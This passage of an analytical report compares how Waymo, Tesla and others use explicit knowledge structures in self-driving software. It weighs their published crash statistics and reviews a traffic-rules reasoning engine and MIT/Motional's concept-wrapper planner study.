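Investigations cover only cases where something went wrong, while data from deployed fleets also include the millions of miles driven without incident. These data come from cars acting on their own detections of real objects, with real consequences. However, no company has published a comparison of the same cars with and without an explicit knowledge layer. The evidence is limited to what companies disclose about their software, how often their cars crash, and a few industrial trials of explicit rules and readable explanations.

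### How much explicit structure the companies keep

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company builds its driving software around one large trained model. One part of the model fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, another is a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, and a third uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The parts exchange learned numerical features and can be trained together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout in readable form, which can be used to check each planned path.

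Those outputs resemble the scene graphs in earlier sections because they contain objects, properties and lanes. But Waymo does not describe an ontology, stored facts about object classes or a reasoner.

Waymo relies on its vision-language model for common sense. Its example is a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but the car should turn round or take another route. Advocates of knowledge graphs would derive this decision from a stored fact about fire. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so the model only supplies hints to faster software.

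Waymo's cars have a separate layer, which the company calls a "hard backstop", that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This sounds like the supervisory layer that Horrocks wants, but Waymo also calls it "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so some of the traffic laws may be encoded in trained weights that nobody can read. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path, so its contribution to safety is unknown.

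In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, defends the extra checks because even the best models "still hallucinate" and a car cannot be refreshed like a web page. But Waymo prefers a few large models to many small ones, because it holds that data should determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". It keeps explicit structure mainly for checking and simulation, and has moved away from it in recognition.

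Its largest disclosed store of explicit knowledge is the map, which it treats as a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility. A map describes particular places, so it can record a pole at a certain spot but doesn't contain the general fact that poles are rigid.

Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, has eight cameras and no LiDAR or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Tesla uses one network to turn sensor input into controls, though Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that the network also receives navigation maps and data on the car's own motion. Tesla has built tools that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes so that engineers can inspect and test the network. The article describes no separate check on the planned path.

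Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports an agreement for the Korean company Kakao Mobility to put its end-to-end model into Kia vans, with Nvidia's Halos platform monitoring the system during operation and handling faults. It is unclear from the announcement whether Halos applies written driving rules.

Mobileye's explicit layer is the RSS distance formula, which can check the choices of any planner, including a learned one. RSS represents gaps and speeds but not what an obstacle is made of. In an essay on end-to-end learning, Mobileye contrasts Tesla's single network with a "well-engineered system" of trained components joined by many lines of code.

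None of the four companies discloses an ontology or knowledge graph that its cars use while driving. They could be using one without saying so, but their published designs give no reason to think they are.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its own crash statistics, which cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. The miles were driven in Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

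| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is at least 85%. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

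Some types of crash are more relevant to obstacle avoidance than others. The next table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

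Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, are the crash type closest to collisions with static obstacles, and Waymo has nearly eliminated the ones that injure people. The low-speed pole collision in Phoenix would not appear in the injury count because it hurt no one. Among the collisions Waymo must report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

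Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. Crashes caused by needless braking, such as for a plastic bag, would fall in the second group, so the figures cannot show whether the cars brake too often.

### How fair the comparison is

Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check it. The crash counts come from federally required reports, the figures for human drivers come from police records, and the company offers the data for download. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

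Waymo compares its vehicles with people driving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

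The comparison with human drivers has other limits. The statistics leave out freeways, the cities have little snow, and the weighting ignores the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

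Empty cars are another complication, because they have nobody inside to injure. The researcher Awad Abdelhalim found that 46% of Waymo's miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025 carried no passenger, according to MIT News' *Autonomous vehicles*. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This addresses the concern about injuries well, but empty trips may also differ in route and timing.

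David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative is more cautious. In an article that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an "equivalent one driven by a human". Waymo has since more than doubled the 127 million miles it was citing, but more miles alone do not make its trips equivalent to human-driven ones.

The reduction in injuries is too large for any one of these factors to explain. But Waymo's statistics cover the whole service across all software releases, so they cannot isolate the effect of its maps, sensors or checking layer.

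### Tesla's figures

Tesla's data are more limited and mix several kinds of driving. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the early service, when human safety monitors accompanied the cars. Fortune (2026) estimated the distance at 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

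This makes the robotaxis look four times worse, but the two figures may not count the same events. Federal rules require operators of automated vehicles to report contacts with very slight damage, while Tesla's figure for human drivers uses the company's own category of minor collision. Tesla's crash descriptions might have resolved this, but according to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla was the only operator to black them out at that time.

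Tesla then began removing the monitors. In July 2026, Elluswamy reported more than 380,000 miles without supervision in six cities and no "notable" incident (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Suppose "notable" covers every crash with an injury, and that human drivers in those cities have the same injury-crash rate as in Waymo's comparison group. Over that distance they would have

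3.77 × 0.38 = 1.4

such crashes on average, and none at all with a probability of e^(−1.4), or about 24%. With Waymo's rate, the probability would be about 78%. A clean record over 380,000 miles therefore cannot show that Tesla drives better than people.

Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reports the next total six weeks later. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving, so the crash count divided by that total should not be called a driverless crash rate.

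Crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis are mixed. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July, both involving a human driver hitting a stopped or parked Tesla. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) states that by November the Cybercab alone had been in eight crashes in two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

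Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, calculates in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles driven, and counts five interventions by remote operators.

Tesla also publishes results for the driver-assistance version that its customers use. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that cars using this version under supervision had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. A person was ready to take over, so the figures measure the human and the network together.

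### Why the two fleets cannot settle the question

Waymo's software keeps more explicit structure than Tesla's, and Waymo has much stronger safety evidence. This does not show that hybrid designs are safer, because the two companies differ in many ways besides software.

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, LiDAR, radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps, continuously updated | Navigation maps |
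| Check on the planned path | Separate layer on the car | None described |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles by June 2026 | 1 million miles by September 2026 |
| Where | Five metropolitan areas, including Austin | Six cities in two states by July 2026 |
| Human help | Remote staff answer the car's questions | Monitors on board at first, then remote operators |
| Crash evidence | Rates against local human drivers | Crash reports and company statements |

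LiDAR and radar could account for much of any gap between Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates, since they detect obstacles that a camera misses in glare or fog. Roads and speeds also affect crash rates. Waymo's rates apply only to ordinary streets, and Tesla has not broken down its latest total by road type. Remote help can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, and neither company's figures show how often this happened.

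Waymo and Tesla both operate in Austin, so comparing them there would remove differences in climate and traffic law, but not in sensors, maps or human help. Waymo had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in the city, against 3.25 for human drivers. Tesla would need many more driverless miles there for a comparison, because at Waymo's rate a fleet has only about one injury crash every two million miles.

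Neither company reports using a knowledge graph, so even a perfectly matched comparison would not test one. But Waymo's record shows that a car can drive safely at scale while representing objects explicitly, using detailed maps and running a separate check on its plans.

### Traffic law as machine-readable rules

The car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA is developing the closest industrial counterpart to a knowledge graph in a car, a "Traffic Rules Engine", through its software venture Ignite. According to FORVIA HELLA (2025), the engine uses sensor and map data to assess whether an automated vehicle's planned manoeuvres comply with the law of the country it drives in. The company presented it as a concept in 2024 and then developed it with the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

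In May 2026, Ignite announced a partnership with Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung bought in 2024. According to *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* (Tarre, 2026), developers translate traffic laws into machine-readable rules, the RDFox reasoner checks the vehicle's behaviour against them, and the software records which rules led to each result. Manufacturers could use these records as evidence when they seek approval to sell a car in Europe.

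*Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (Kortmann, 2026), an abstract for a November talk by Ignite's technology chief, goes further. It describes rules that run inside the driving software, resolve conflicts the same way every time and produce proof trees, step-by-step records of how a conclusion follows. That would address the conflicts between rules that language models fail to resolve. But the announcements differ on how far the work has come. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* calls the product "simulation-based software". In July, Larkin wrote that the partners had demonstrated the architecture, but he qualified his forecast of its importance with "if successful".

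RDFox could solve one problem from the bag example, where the old permission to drive on stayed in place after the label was corrected. According to Oxford Semantic Technologies' *Autonomous Vehicles*, the reasoner updates its knowledge when old information disappears as well as when new information arrives. Deleting "object 8 is a plastic bag" should therefore also remove any permission that depended on it. The page's claim that RDFox "guarantees truth" is too strong, since the detector can still supply a false fact.

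The partners have published no measurements, such as the number of scenarios, error rate or reasoning time, and they name no test vehicle. Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) lists a talk by Kortmann that presents legal compliance as a complement to functional safety, so obstacle avoidance is not the aim. A car that drives over a garden gnome in its own lane, within the speed limit, may not break any rule about lanes, signs or right of way. Traffic codes usually also include a general duty of care, but a program could apply it to the gnome only if it had facts about how dangerous the object is.

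Nearly all the supporting statements come from people who sell the product, including Horrocks. According to Larkin (2026), in *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement*, the partners want the rules to check a learned driver, not replace it. To judge such a check, a buyer would need to know how many manoeuvres it blocked, how many of those it blocked by mistake, and how long its slowest decision took.

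### Readable concepts in a real car

The robotaxi developer Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a different kind of explicit layer on a real vehicle. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) introduced the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of a trained planner and turns its internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The planner's last stage must base its choice of path on these concepts, so the displayed concept influenced the decision. This is not guaranteed for an explanation generated afterwards by another model.

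CW-Net contains no ontology, stored facts or written rules. It learned its concepts from 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Training on such labels is the most effective remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but the preprint still reports a concept accuracy of only 54%. The planner can therefore actually brake because of a concept that is wrong about the road.

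The team ran CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver on a private track. Tomov (2026) adds in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the car also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. The system's explanations improved predictions of the car's behaviour, both by the safety driver and by 120 participants in an online study. CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners in benchmark tests.

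In one incident on the track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though none was there. A reasoner's trace could have revealed the same error, but this benefit of inspection does not require a knowledge graph.

In the other, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display showed that it was not. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a simple, separate emergency-braking system stopped the car. Learned drivers in simulators have failed in the same way, detecting an obstacle and then planning a path into it. CW-Net only made the problem visible, which made the safety driver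 more careful.

Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so the incidents do not show how its current robotaxis drive. Seven of the paper's nine authors, including Motional's chief executive, work for the company. The study did not measure whether explanations reduce collisions. In a car with no safety driver, nobody would be watching the display, so any safety gain would have to come from engineers using the concepts to find and fix faults.
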